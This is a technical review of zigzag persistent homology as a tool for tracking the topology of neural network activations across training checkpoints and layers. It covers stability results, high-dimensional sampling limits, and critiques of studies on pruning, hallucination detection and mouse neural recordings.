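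Suppose that during a training run, the only edge linking two groups of inputs goes missing at checkpoint 5. The groups separate and rejoin, which adds a short bar around checkpoint 5, but the main component's bar still runs from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 10.

Kim and Mémoli's theorem limits how much the barcode for components can change when edges briefly go missing, but not when edges briefly appear. Suppose the two groups stay 0.81 apart in one run, but in the other they come within 0.79 of each other at checkpoint 5 only. They merge for that checkpoint, the second group's bar splits into 0 to 4 and 6 to 10, and the barcode again moves by 5. The theorem does not bound this change because the groups in the first run never come within 0.79 of each other, which makes Kim and Mémoli's distance between the two runs infinite.

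One easy repair is to add the edges from neighbouring checkpoints to each checkpoint. Kim and Mémoli analyse this kind of smoothing for components and show that if a component splits and rejoins in less than 2ε, pooling over ε on each side removes the split. For the broken loop, pooling each checkpoint with the one before and the one after restores the missing edge, and the bar runs from 0 to 10 again. But the stray edge between the two groups would now last for three checkpoints instead of one, and pooling can create loops that no original checkpoint has. It also blurs the timing of every event by a checkpoint, which is a drawback when dating a phase change.

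### Letting the distance vary too

Since the ordinary theorem works by varying the distance, one remedy is to compute an ordinary barcode at every checkpoint and put the results side by side. *Capturing Dynamics of Time-Varying Data via Topology* (Xian, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reviews several ways of doing this. One of them, a vineyard, stacks the barcodes and draws a curve, called a vine, through the successive positions of each bar. The stack is stable, but the vines are not, because when two bars nearly coincide and then separate, a small change in the data can switch which bar each vine follows.

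A crocker plot omits the vines and shows only the number of holes at each time and distance. Like the loop count for the months and tenses, this number can jump after a small change in the data, and with more positions around the circle the jump could be arbitrarily large. Xian and colleagues therefore introduce the crocker stack, which adds a smoothing parameter α and, at each distance r, counts only the holes that exist throughout the range from r − α to r + α. They prove that the stack changes continuously with the data. For example, with tenses 0.7 apart, r = 0.8 and α = 0.1, a hole must last from 0.7 to 0.9 to count. The month loop still counts because its bar runs from 0.52 to 1.73, but the twelve squares no longer do because their bars end at 0.87.

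However, a crocker stack treats every checkpoint separately, so it can't show whether a loop at one checkpoint is the same loop as at an earlier one. *Spatio-temporal Persistent Homology for Dynamic Metric Spaces* (Kim and Mémoli, 2019) gives an example of what this misses. Two systems each have three points on a line, with two of the points fixed at −1 and 1. At time t, the third point is at sin t in the first system and at |sin t| in the second. The two systems have the same shape at every moment, possibly mirrored, so any summary that treats moments separately gives identical results for both. But the moving point meets both fixed points in the first system and only the one at 1 in the second.

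They solve this by building a complex for every combination of a time window and a distance r. Each complex joins two points if they come within r of each other at any time in the window, and fills in every group of points that are all joined to each other. Widening the window or raising r can only add to the complex, so all the inclusions point forwards. In the three-point example, with r = 0 and a window from π/2 to 3π/2, the first system has one component and the second has two.

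The resulting homology is stable in every dimension. The comparison between systems now allows for errors in distance as well as in time:

min { d_X(s) : |s − t| ≤ ε } ≤ d_Y(t) + 2ε.

Kim and Mémoli prove that the interleaving distance between the two modules is at most twice the smallest ε that works in both directions. The two runs in the broken-bar example differ by 0.02 in the length of one edge, so ε = 0.01 is enough. The modules are therefore at most 0.02 apart, whereas the plain zigzag barcodes were 5 apart.

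This stability has several costs:

- **No barcode.** The module has three parameters, namely the start of the window, its end and the distance. Modules of this kind do not generally split into bars.
- **Hard comparisons.** Computing the interleaving distance between such modules is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Kim and Mémoli instead compare rank invariants, which record how many holes survive from each window and distance to each larger combination. These are also stable, but they have six parameters, so a grid with 100 values for each could have up to 10¹² entries. For components, a simpler count with three parameters is enough.
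- **An exchange rate.** The formula uses the same ε for time and distance, so a researcher has to decide how much distance one checkpoint is worth.
- **Extra triangles.** The window complexes are the filled unions described earlier, so their holes need not agree with those of a true zigzag.

Dey and Samaga's quasi-zigzag persistence stays closer to the original method. It keeps the zigzag along time and adds an ordinary filtration along distance, so the complexes form a grid. In the broken-bar example, the loop at checkpoint 5 is missing at distance 0.80 but present at 0.82, and the grid records how close it was to the cutoff. But a grid does not generally split into bars either, so this method also needs another kind of summary.

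### Interpolating between checkpoints

Ferrari and colleagues keep both the barcode and the fixed cutoff, but let bars begin and end between checkpoints. They give every piece of a fixed complex a value at each checkpoint and draw a straight line between successive values. If a piece has values v_k and v_{k+1} on either side of the cutoff c, it enters or leaves at time

t = k + (c − v_k) / (v_{k+1} − v_k).

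The same formula works for edge lengths. The next table applies it to the broken loop, whose critical edge has length 0.79 at checkpoints 4 and 6.

| Length at checkpoint 5 | Bars | Distance from the unbroken barcode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| 0.801 | 0 to 4.91 and 5.09 to 10 | 5 |
| 0.810 | 0 to 4.50 and 5.50 to 10 | 5 |

The endpoints now move smoothly as the edge gets longer, and the narrow gap in the second row shows that the bar only just broke. The bottleneck distance still jumps from 0 to 5 as soon as the bar breaks.

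Ferrari and colleagues prove that, except on a set of inputs with measure zero, the barcode is locally Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in the values move it by at most a constant times their size. Any input with an edge whose length at checkpoint 5 is exactly 0.800 must belong to the exceptional set, because the barcode jumps there. The team wanted to train models by gradient descent, and they argue that the exceptions are rare enough in practice for that to work, although the usual convergence guarantees do not apply. Measure zero is less reassuring for a diagnostic, because a run with thousands of edges within 0.001 of the cutoff is close to many exceptions, and an error of that size can move an edge across the cutoff and make the barcode jump.

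The constant also depends on how fast an edge's length crosses the cutoff. If the length rises from 0.7995 to 0.8005 between two checkpoints, adding 0.0003 to both values moves the crossing by 0.3 of the interval between them. If it rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the same error moves the crossing by only 0.0015 of the interval. Interpolated births and deaths are therefore most precise where distances change quickly, which should help date a phase change, provided that the distances change roughly linearly between checkpoints.

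## Do high-dimensional activations meet the sampling assumptions?

A barcode can describe how these particular probe inputs lie relative to one another, and this reading needs no further justification. It can also be evidence about the shape of the region of activation space where the network puts all inputs of some kind, if the probe set is treated as a sample from that region. Researchers need this second reading to say what the network represents in general, but it fails if the sample is too sparse, noisy or unrepresentative.

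### What the theorems require

*Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2008) gives the best-known result. It applies to manifolds, which are smooth shapes with the same dimension k everywhere, such as a circle (k = 1) or the surface of a ball (k = 2). How hard a manifold is to sample depends on its reach τ, the largest distance such that every point nearer than τ to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. Tight bends and parts that almost touch make the reach smaller. For example, two parallel sheets 0.1 apart have a reach of at most 0.05.

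Niyogi and colleagues draw n points uniformly at random from a manifold M and place a ball of radius ε around each. If ε < τ/2, the union of the balls has the same homology as M with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n > β₁ · (log β₂ + log(1/δ)),

β₁ = vol(M) / (cosᵏθ₁ · vol B(ε/4)), β₂ = vol(M) / (cosᵏθ₂ · vol B(ε/8)).

Here B(r) is a k-dimensional ball of radius r, and the angles θ₁ = arcsin(ε/8τ) and θ₂ = arcsin(ε/16τ) correct for curvature. Roughly, β₁ is the number of small balls that would cover M, and the logarithms account for random points landing in the same places. With ε at its limit and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 174 points for a circle of radius 1 and about 3.6 million for a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1.

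These numbers err on the safe side. Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy*, separate two quantities. The gap is the largest distance from any point of the shape to its nearest sample point, and the noise is the largest distance from any sample point to the shape. Some ball radius is sure to give the right homology if the gap stays below these limits:

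| Situation | Limit on the gap, as a fraction of the reach |
|---|---|
| Manifold, no noise | 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 |
| Any shape with positive reach, no noise | √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 |
| Either kind of shape, noise as large as the gap | 3 − √8 ≈ 0.17 |

For a noiseless circle, six evenly spaced points are enough, and 32 random points are enough 95% of the time. For shapes of dimension two or more, the limits cannot be loosened in general, because Attali and colleagues construct shapes and samples beyond them for which no ball radius gives the right homology.

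The union of balls corresponds to the Čech rule. The Vietoris–Rips rule fills some triangles earlier, but any hole that survives in the Čech complex while the radius grows by a factor of √2 also appears in a Vietoris–Rips complex. *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points* (2025) extends the theorems to curved surrounding spaces. This would matter if someone rescaled all activation vectors to length 1, which puts them on a sphere.

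All of this concerns a single cloud. A zigzag over training also needs one cutoff that suits every checkpoint, even if training enlarges or shrinks the whole cloud. The bars can still be wrong when the homology is right at every checkpoint, as the example where input e replaced d showed. Oudot and Sheehy's *Zigzag Zoology* analyses how well zigzags of Vietoris–Rips complexes separate signal from noise, but those zigzags approximate one fixed shape with a changing sample and distance. The results therefore do not carry over to a shape that changes during training.

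### Too few points for the dimension

The number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Covering a cube of side 1 with a grid of spacing 1/4 takes about 4⁵ = 1,024 points in five dimensions and 4²⁰, or about 10¹², in twenty. The twenty-dimensional grid still covers its cube less well, because the centre of a cell is 0.56 from the nearest grid point, compared with 0.28 in five dimensions.

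Studies of language models use a few hundred points. Gardinazzi and colleagues, for example, used clouds of 500 prompts. If 500 points were spread evenly through a cube of side 1, neighboring points would be about 0.29 apart in five dimensions and 0.73 apart in twenty.

A better algorithm would not solve this problem. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) studies the error rate of the best possible method. It compares two shapes that differ only in one small region. The first is two parallel discs joined around the rim, and the second is the same except for a hole through the middle of both discs. Suppose the discs are five-dimensional with a radius of 0.95, and the hole has a radius of 0.2. If we draw 500 random points from the first shape, there is about an 87% chance that none of them falls where the hole would be. No method can reliably tell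 which shape such a sample came from.

The sampling assumptions depend on the intrinsic dimension of the activations, not on the thousands of coordinates in each vector. Even then, one large hole can be easier to find than the intrinsic dimension suggests. Suppose a cloud follows a circle of radius 1 and also varies in 18 other directions, so its intrinsic dimension is 19. If the standard deviation in each of those 18 directions is 0.05, two inputs at the same place on the circle are typically 0.3 apart, and the loop is easy to see. If the standard deviation is 0.5, they are typically 3 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter.

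The theorems do not cover the nearest-neighbour rule, which creates loops whatever the underlying shape. Gardinazzi and colleagues joined each prompt to its four nearest neighbours. If two prompts are joined whenever either is among the other's four nearest, 500 prompts have between 1,000 and 2,000 edges. A connected graph with 500 points and 1,500 edges has 1,001 independent loops before any triangles are filled. The team chose four neighbours because that number gave the most holes, which is a poor criterion if each hole is supposed to reflect an underlying shape. But they interpret the holes as a record of how the model rearranges the prompts. This is the first reading of a barcode, and it does not depend on these theorems.

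### Did the loop form, or only become visible?

The intrinsic dimension can change during training, which changes the number of sample points needed. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and found that loops became more prominent when the networks began to generalise. They also estimated the local dimension from 2,000 activation vectors in the second layer. It rose to between 20 and 25 while the network was memorising the training data, then dropped to about 5 at the transition to generalisation.

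The estimator uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the farther neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearer one, which is about 1.15 times in five dimensions and 1.04 times in twenty.

By the grid calculation, 2,000 points are far too few for 20 dimensions but roughly enough for 5. A loop could therefore appear at the transition partly because the sample had become adequate. In the example of the circle with 18 other directions, a loop would appear if the spread in those directions fell from 0.5 to 0.05 during training, even though the circle had not changed. Tang and colleagues describe something similar, writing that the loop structure "becomes geometrically apparent only after this compression". Compression is a real change in the network, but it is different from building a circle.

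That explanation is only a possibility for this study, because the main loop results come from a different cloud, the token embeddings, which are the vectors the network assigns to the numbers before any layer processes them. This cloud has one point for every number the network can receive, between 113 and 197 depending on the modulus, so it is a complete population rather than a sample. Tang and colleagues did not estimate its local dimension. Measuring dimension and holes on the same cloud would show whether the two change together.

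### When all distances become similar

Noise in many dimensions hides a loop in a different way. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a d-dimensional space and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If two points are a distance D apart on the clean circle, their expected squared distance after the noise is

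D² + 2σ²d.

With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the noise term is 6.25. The noise moves two points at the same place on the circle from 0 to about 2.5 apart, and two at opposite ends from 2 to about 3.2 apart. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical distances are 22.63 and 22.72, a ratio of 1.004. Individual distances also vary by about 0.25 from pair to pair, nearly three times the 0.09 difference that the circle contributes.

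Damrich and colleagues scored loop detection by

s = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁,

where p₁ and p₂ are the lengths of the two longest loop bars. They set the score to zero if no bar's end distance was at least 1.25 times its starting distance. With ordinary Euclidean distances in 50 dimensions, the score reached zero at about σ = 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, it reached zero at about 30 dimensions. In both cases the circle accounts for about a third of the total variance, since its share is roughly 1/(1 + σ²d). As a rough guide, a loop that accounts for much less than a third of a cloud's variance may not show up in Euclidean distances if the remaining variance is spread evenly over many directions.

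In a network's activations, differences between inputs other than the feature being studied act as noise. When researchers look for the weekday circle, for example, the topic and wording of each sentence are noise. There is no measurement noise in the usual sense, because the same input normally gives the same activation at a given checkpoint. The variation between inputs is not independent across coordinates, so the Gaussian figures are only a guide.

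Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, study how noise affects Vietoris–Rips barcodes when the number of points stays fixed and the dimension d grows without limit. They prove that the bottleneck distance between the clean and noisy barcodes for components grows like √(2νd)/4, where ν is the variance of the noise in each coordinate, and that the distance for loops and higher-dimensional holes stays bounded but does not shrink to zero.

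A barcode can lose every original loop and still be within a bounded bottleneck distance of the original barcode. The noisy bars move to ever larger distances, but their lengths stay bounded, so the bottleneck distance stays bounded even if all of them are left unpaired. With the Čech rule, even the bottleneck distance eventually exceeds any bound.

### Possible repairs

Although distances become similar, a point's nearest neighbours can still carry information about the shape. Damrich and colleagues therefore join each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure distances by random walks on the resulting graph. If H_ij is the average number of steps that a random walker needs to get from point i to point j, the effective resistance between them is

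R_ij = (H_ij + H_ji) / vol(G),

where vol(G) is the sum of all the points' numbers of neighbours. In large graphs, R_ij comes to depend almost entirely on how many neighbours i and j have, so the team uses a version that corrects for this. Diffusion distance is similar but compares where two walkers, one starting at i and one at j, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

Random walks help because they average over many paths. A single stray edge across a circle is a short cut that can ruin shortest-path distances, but few random walks take it. On the noisy circle in 50 dimensions, shortest-path distances on the same kind of graph were only slightly better than Euclidean ones, so the nearest-neighbour rule alone may give little protection against noise.

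Damrich and colleagues tested the methods on five artificial shapes and on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. On the artificial shapes in 50 dimensions, the two random-walk distances, effective resistance and diffusion distance, beat all the alternatives except on a torus (the surface of a ring). On the torus, effective resistance did about as well as Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did poorly until they sampled it more densely. On the cell data, the random-walk distances scored highest across all six sets. For malaria parasites, they recovered both known cycles with scores above 0.9, while the standard method missed them.

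These benchmarks probably overstate how well the methods work, because the team knew how many loops to expect and reported the best settings for each data set. The team has no proof that random-walk distances overcome the problem, and these distances eventually fail too, though only at more than ten times the dimension where Euclidean distance fails. The tests also used one cloud at a time. In a zigzag, a few changed edges in the neighbour graph could alter distances throughout the cloud, and the tests don't measure how often that would break a bar.

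Another option is to reduce the dimension first with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Hiraoka and colleagues study normalised PCA, which keeps the first few components and rescales them. They prove that this stops the bars from drifting away, but not that it recovers the original barcode. For a fixed number of points, the barcode of the compressed data approaches that of compressed noise as the dimension grows.

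Damrich and colleagues found that PCA works well only with the right number of components, because too few remove part of the shape and too many leave noise in. With a suitable number, PCA matched effective resistance on the circle but did worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched almost into a figure-eight.

### Is there a well-behaved shape at all?

The theorems also need an underlying shape with positive reach. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests a stricter condition on the token embeddings of four language models, including GPT-2. On a k-dimensional manifold with little curvature, doubling a small radius around a token should multiply the number of other tokens inside it by about 2ᵏ. The test rejects this pattern for some tokens in each of the four models. This is evidence against a smooth manifold in the embeddings, but it does not show whether activations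 in later layers form one.

A shape can have positive reach without being a manifold, and it may have a boundary or parts of different dimensions. But its reach is zero if parts of it cross or meet at an inward corner. Suppose a network uses two directions at right angles, but never both at once. The activations then form an L, and some points arbitrarily close to the corner have two nearest points on the L, so the reach is zero. Such corners could be common if SAEs describe activations correctly, because different inputs would then lie on different flat pieces that meet where features switch off. An SAE with 32 active units also allows up to 32 directions of variation at each point, for which the grid calculation gives about 10¹⁹ points.

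When the reach is zero, these theorems do not guarantee a correct barcode, though it may still be correct. A dense sample of the L, for example, would still show one component and no loop. For shapes made of several pieces, *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference* (2010) gives bounds on how many points are needed to decide which points belong to the same piece.

Activation clouds also tend to be far longer in some directions than in others, which reduces the reach. An ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.1 has 99% of its variance along the long axis, and its reach is only 0.01 because it bends tightly at its ends. Meeting the limit for noiseless manifolds then takes about 350 evenly spaced points, compared with six for a circle of radius 1. About 40 points are enough to produce a loop, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary here, but the loop would fill in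 at a scale of roughly 0.2, the width of the ellipse.

Real clouds can be even more uneven. The dominant direction that distorts TopK dictionaries held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined. It accounts for the same share of the average squared distance between inputs. Leaving out the first position in each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For models like Qwen, a researcher could remove the direction before measuring distances. The same rule should apply at every checkpoint, since removing the direction at only some checkpoints could itself make bars begin or end.

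### Prompts are not a random sample

Niyogi and colleagues assume uniform random sampling. Balakrishnan and colleagues allow uneven sampling but require the probability density to stay above a fixed minimum everywhere on the shape. A hand-written probe set does not come from any known distribution, so it is unclear which shape it is supposed to sample.

Sampling prompts at random from a large body of text would fix this but miss rare structure. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a month, and all months are equally common, a random sample needs about 37,000 sentences on average to include all twelve. A researcher who wants to see the month circle therefore has to choose sentences about months. The loop then shows that the network arranges those sentences in a ring, but it doesn't show that rings are common in the network's activations.

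The barcode does not show how much of the data a loop involves. *Robust statistics, hypothesis testing, and confidence intervals for persistent homology* (2012) points out that homology cannot distinguish holes in improbable regions from those in probable ones. Twelve sentences about months in a probe set of 500 could produce as long a bar as a ring through all 500. Anyone who reports a long bar should therefore also report how many inputs lie near its loop.

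### What subsampling error bars measure

Gardinazzi and colleagues divided the first 8,000 prompts of a data set into 16 subsets of 500 and computed a zigzag for each. Their plots show the mean of each summary across the subsets, with a band of one standard deviation. The band shows how much the result would typically change with another 500 prompts from the same source. It does not include variation from the choice of data set or number of neighbours, which the team varied separately, or from retraining the model with another seed.

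The band also misses any error that all the subsets share. On the circle in 50 dimensions with σ = 0.25, every subset of 500 points would probably fail to show the loop, so the subsets would all give nearly the same wrong answer. The sampling theorems do not easily provide a better error bar. In *Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams*, Fasy and colleagues (2013) note that one set of convergence results for barcodes is difficult to turn into confidence intervals because the formulas contain unknown constants.

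Zigzags over training have a further problem because they use the same inputs at every checkpoint. Suppose the underlying shape is a filled disc, but by chance no probe input lands in one part of it. The inputs around the gap can form a loop. If training leaves their arrangement roughly unchanged, the loop survives across checkpoints and produces a long bar. As with the twelve squares in the tense example, the bar's length shows only how long the gap lasted, not how large it was.

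Another subset would have gaps in other places, so its loops would differ. But every subset has accidental gaps, so the number of long bars might stay about the same, and its average over subsets would then have a narrow error band even if none of the loops were real. Changing the size of the subsets is more informative. With the nearest-neighbour rule, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the number of accidental loops, while a well-sampled circle still contributes only one.

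## What has zigzag persistence shown about neural networks so far?

Zigzags computed across the layers of trained networks are also relevant to studying training, because they show how zigzag barcodes behave on real activations and, in a few cases, test whether following holes tells us more than counting them.

### Layers as time steps

Most of this work follows the design of Gardinazzi and colleagues, which uses subsets of 500 prompts, four nearest neighbours and intersection bridges. They studied four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contributed one point per layer, its activation at the last word piece, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. A bar therefore covers the layers through which a hole among the prompts persists.

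They summarised the bars with two descriptors. Births' relative frequency measures how the births of new holes are distributed over the layers, and inter-layer persistence measures how well holes survive from one layer to another. In simplified form, for holes of dimension p,

F_p(ℓ) = (bars that begin at layer ℓ) / (all bars),

P_p(ℓ, m) = (bars that cover both ℓ and m) / (bars that cover ℓ).

Suppose a model has 100 loops at every layer. If the same 100 loops last through every layer, all of them are born at the first layer and P₁ is 1 for every pair of layers. If each loop lasts for only one layer, 100 new loops are born at each layer and P₁ between different layers is 0.

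The team found four phases across the four models. The prompts' relative positions change quickly in the early layers, then settle into long-lived relations in the middle layers. The model then adjusts these relations in a transitional phase, and the prompts rearrange again near the output.

A follow-up by Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, applied the same descriptors to Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4, using a data set of film reviews. It reports three phases: rapid early change, a stable middle and a final reorganisation. The missing phase could reflect a real difference, since the two studies used different models and data, or it could depend on where the boundaries are drawn on a gradually changing curve. Both studies found change, then stability, then change again, but the number of phases seems less certain.

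Other groups have adopted the method. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) applies it to a 12-layer network that makes predictions from tables, which gives 12 layer positions and 11 bridges. It uses four neighbours by default because the earlier work did.

### Which layers can a model do without?

The descriptors would be more convincing if they predicted something about the model, and pruning can test this. If the holes among the prompts barely change across a block of layers, those layers may be doing little, and deleting them might do little harm. Gardinazzi and colleagues chose blocks this way, removed them and tested the shortened models on standard benchmarks.

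The shortened models performed about as well as models pruned with simpler similarity measures, which compare a prompt's activations before and after a block. Llama 2, however, scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when pruned with the zigzag criterion than with the simpler measures. So the barcode identifies layers that a model can often do without, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it to a measure that takes less compute.

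The reasoning behind the criterion also has a gap. A layer that rotated every activation by the same amount would leave every bar intact, but removing it could still ruin the model, because later layers were trained on the rotated activations. Comparing activations directly before and after the layer would detect the rotation.

In the follow-up, removing blocks from high-persistence regions preserved performance on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples. Gardinazzi and colleagues saw the same trend in OSS-20B, though that model was more sensitive to pruning. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images and text, and uses individual tokens instead of whole prompts as points.

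### From layers to checkpoints

Gardinazzi and colleagues suggested extending the construction to training, which would require no changes to it. So far, researchers have followed training with ordinary persistence. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, for example, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used it to follow the fine-tuning of four language models.

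However, a long bar means something different across layers, because even an untrained network could produce one. In most language models, each layer adds an update to the previous layer's output. If the update is small, each prompt keeps most of its neighbours from one layer to the next, whatever the model has learned.

Unlike layers, checkpoints do not pass activations to one another. The network at step 30,000 computes its own from the prompt, so its activation cloud resembles the one from step 20,000 only because the weights are similar. If a loop lasts for ten checkpoints, ten versions of the network have each produced it separately. This makes a long bar over training somewhat more interesting than one over layers, although slowly changing weights can also preserve an accidental gap in the probe set.

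The descriptors also need more care with checkpoints than with layers. Layers come in a fixed order with nothing between them, but a researcher chooses which checkpoints to save. Suppose a network gains one lasting loop every 100 steps, and the checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The last three then record 10, 20 and 40 births. The relative frequency of births doubles each time, which looks like acceleration even though the rate is constant. Dividing by the number of steps between checkpoints corrects this, but it can't recover loops that appear and vanish between two checkpoints.

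The relative frequency of births at a checkpoint also depends on the whole run. If 40 of 200 bars begin at checkpoint 10, the relative frequency there is 0.2. If further training adds another 200 bars, it falls to 0.1, although checkpoint 10 has not changed. Detecting a phase change during training would therefore require the raw number of births, or a comparison with earlier checkpoints only.

However, researchers can check a result about training by adding more checkpoints. If a burst of births at step 5,000 marks a real event, it should stay near step 5,000 when they add checkpoints around it. The same check isn't possible across depth, because they can't insert a layer between layers 10 and 11 of a finished model.

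Pruning has no counterpart in training because deleting a saved checkpoint does not affect later networks, whereas deleting a layer changes the model's output. A zigzag over training therefore needs outside evidence, such as a known jump in accuracy, to show that its events matter. The phases found across layers don't provide that evidence because they are stages in how a trained model processes a prompt, not phase changes in training.

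### Does following a hole add anything to counting holes?

The clearest comparison comes from the figure-eight task of Ferrari and colleagues. The closed loop switches sides every 16 frames in the slow class and every 2 frames in the fast class. The loop counts are identical, but the barcodes are very different. One slow example has three bars, the longest covering 48% of the time axis, while one fast example has seventeen, the longest covering 6%.

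Both methods used the same small network to read their barcodes. The frame-by-frame method received all 32 barcodes in the right order, so the only difference was that it did not match loops between frames. The table gives the mean accuracy on held-out data, where guessing would score 0.500. In the learned versions, a second network selects which nodes to include.

| How nodes enter the complex | Zigzag | Frame by frame |
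|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that removes the decoy | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Fixed rule that cannot identify the decoy | 0.540 | 0.500 |
| Learned rule, best of four runs | 0.995 | 0.755 |
| Learned rule, all 80 runs | 0.893 | 0.635 |

The first row isolates the value of the matching. Ferrari and colleagues designed that comparison to produce the largest possible gap, and it did. But frame-by-frame persistence partly recovers once it can learn its own rule, because the network can encode information about time in the values it gives the nodes. Training the zigzag version was also not fully reliable, as 22 of its 80 runs failed to reach an accuracy of 0.9.

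A further limitation that matters for checkpoints is that the experiment does not show that the problem needs topology, only that a zigzag can beat frame-by-frame persistence. With the decoy removed, a program could solve the task by counting how often nodes switch on or off, since they switch eight times as often in the fast class.

Their other experiment uses the length of bars as something to minimise. Sixteen fixed sensors form a grid with nine square gaps, each of which is a loop, and three robots move around for 30 frames to fill them. Since a robot can fill only one gap at a time, at least six gaps are open at every moment, and the loop count can never fall below six. The team adjusted the robots' paths to reduce

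Σ max(0, bar length − 6)²,

which penalises only gaps that stay open for more than six frames. The median length of the longest bar fell to 9.4 frames, compared with 21.3 when the objective ignored the holes. When they instead minimised the total length of all the bars, the longest was still 21.6 frames.

So the lifetimes of holes can carry useful information that their total number doesn't. The sensor grid is an unusually clear case, though, because we know in advance what each loop means, and a separate calculation of the area covered confirmed that the longest bar closely tracked the longest real gap. If we don't know what a loop in activation space means, we can't check its bar in this way.

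*HalluZig* compares zigzag persistence with ordinary persistence on real language models. For each layer, Samaga and colleagues built a graph whose points are tokens and whose edges are the strongest 10% of attention weights, averaged over the layer's attention heads. They linked the layers with union bridges and trained a classifier to predict from the loop barcode whether the text contains a false statement. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 12.78% higher with the zigzag than with ordinary persistence computed separately at each layer.

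This is the most direct evidence here that following holes helps with a real network, but it comes from a small sample. The test set from FAVA, a set of human-labeled passages, probably held 92 passages, because the accuracy of every individual run is a multiple of 1/92. One passage therefore changes a run's accuracy by about 1.1 points.

Comparisons with other detectors are mixed. The usual score is AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random false text above a random true one. On FAVA, the best zigzag runs for three models scored 82 to 83, and the averages over five random seeds were about 79. A simpler attention score reached 68 to 72, but unlike the zigzag classifier, it does not learn from labelled examples.

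A fairer comparison is with methods that train a classifier on the eigenvalues of the attention matrices. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the zigzag method averaged 65.9 and 62.1 for two models, while the eigenvalue methods scored 58.9 and 53.9. On NQ-Open, which has more ordinary questions, the zigzag method averaged 68.3 and 67.3, while the best eigenvalue methods scored 74.8 and 69.4. The main results of Samaga and colleagues give the zigzag method's best run rather than its average, so they don't show that it averaged lower than the best eigenvalue method for the second model on NQ-Open.

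Their explanation for the method's success also remains untested. They suggest that true statements produce long-lived loops and false ones produce many short-lived loops. Yet before training the classifier, they discard all bars with a persistence below 5. Raising this minimum to 11 barely changed the AUROC in the setting used for their main results (73.4 against 74.1). The classifier evidently works without the shortest loops, though these could still differ between true and false statements.

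Gardinazzi, Ansuini and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on biological networks in *Zigzag Persistence of Neural Responses to Time-Varying Stimuli*. They used recordings of several thousand neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice as the mice watched videos. For each frame, they built a complex from the regions with above-average activity, and they linked the frames through intersections. They then tested whether the loop barcodes from repeated showings of the same video clustered together.

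They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. In one mouse, the scores were 0.945 for natural scenes, 0.702 for random patterns and 0.619 for waves. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores to 0.194, 0.018 and −0.005.

The order of the frames clearly matters, but this control does not show how much following individual loops helps. If each showing was shuffled differently, a plain curve of loop counts over time would have been scrambled just as badly. Comparing the results with the unshuffled curve would have been more informative.

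The barcodes carried less information about broader categories. A classifier identified the type of video with an accuracy of 0.69 in the same mouse, but always guessing "natural" would have scored 0.59 on one test split, where 35 of the 59 videos were natural scenes. Accuracy was 0.36 for identifying which of the five mice had produced a recording.

### A transition with a known location

None of these studies had a known transition to find. Tymochko, Munch and Khasawneh (2020), in *Using Zigzag Persistent Homology to Detect Hopf Bifurcations in Dynamical Systems*, did. In a Hopf bifurcation, a system that used to settle at a fixed point starts to cycle instead, so a plot of its states changes from a small cluster to a ring. They tested a model of how cells break down sugar,

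dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y, dy/dt = b − ay − x²y,

where x and y are the concentrations of two chemicals. They held a at 0.1, varied b, and looked for the range of b in which the system cycles.

Standard stability analysis gives the exact answer. The fixed point is at x = b and y = b/(a + b²), and it changes stability when

b⁴ + (2a − 1)b² + a + a² = 0.

For a = 0.1, the positive solutions are b ≈ 0.42 and b ≈ 0.79, and the system cycles between them.

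For each value of b, the team simulated the system and used only the measurements of x. They plotted each measurement against the one three time steps later, which turns a regular oscillation into a ring. They kept 20 well-spread points, joined those within 0.25 of each other, and linked neighbouring values of b with unions. The longest loop bar appeared at b = 0.45 and disappeared at b = 0.80. Its endpoints imply that the team sampled b in steps of 0.05. If so, 0.45 is the first sampled value inside the true range and 0.80 is the first beyond it, so no method could have located the transitions more accurately from these samples.

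The method succeeded here, but the conditions were favourable. The transition consists of a ring appearing and disappearing, which is what a loop bar records. But a network can change its behaviour without forming a ring. The plots were also two-dimensional, and the simulated data had no added noise. Tymochko and colleagues tuned the joining distance by hand and note that their method lacks theoretical guarantees. Someone looking for an unknown phase change would have to choose that distance without a known result to tune it against.

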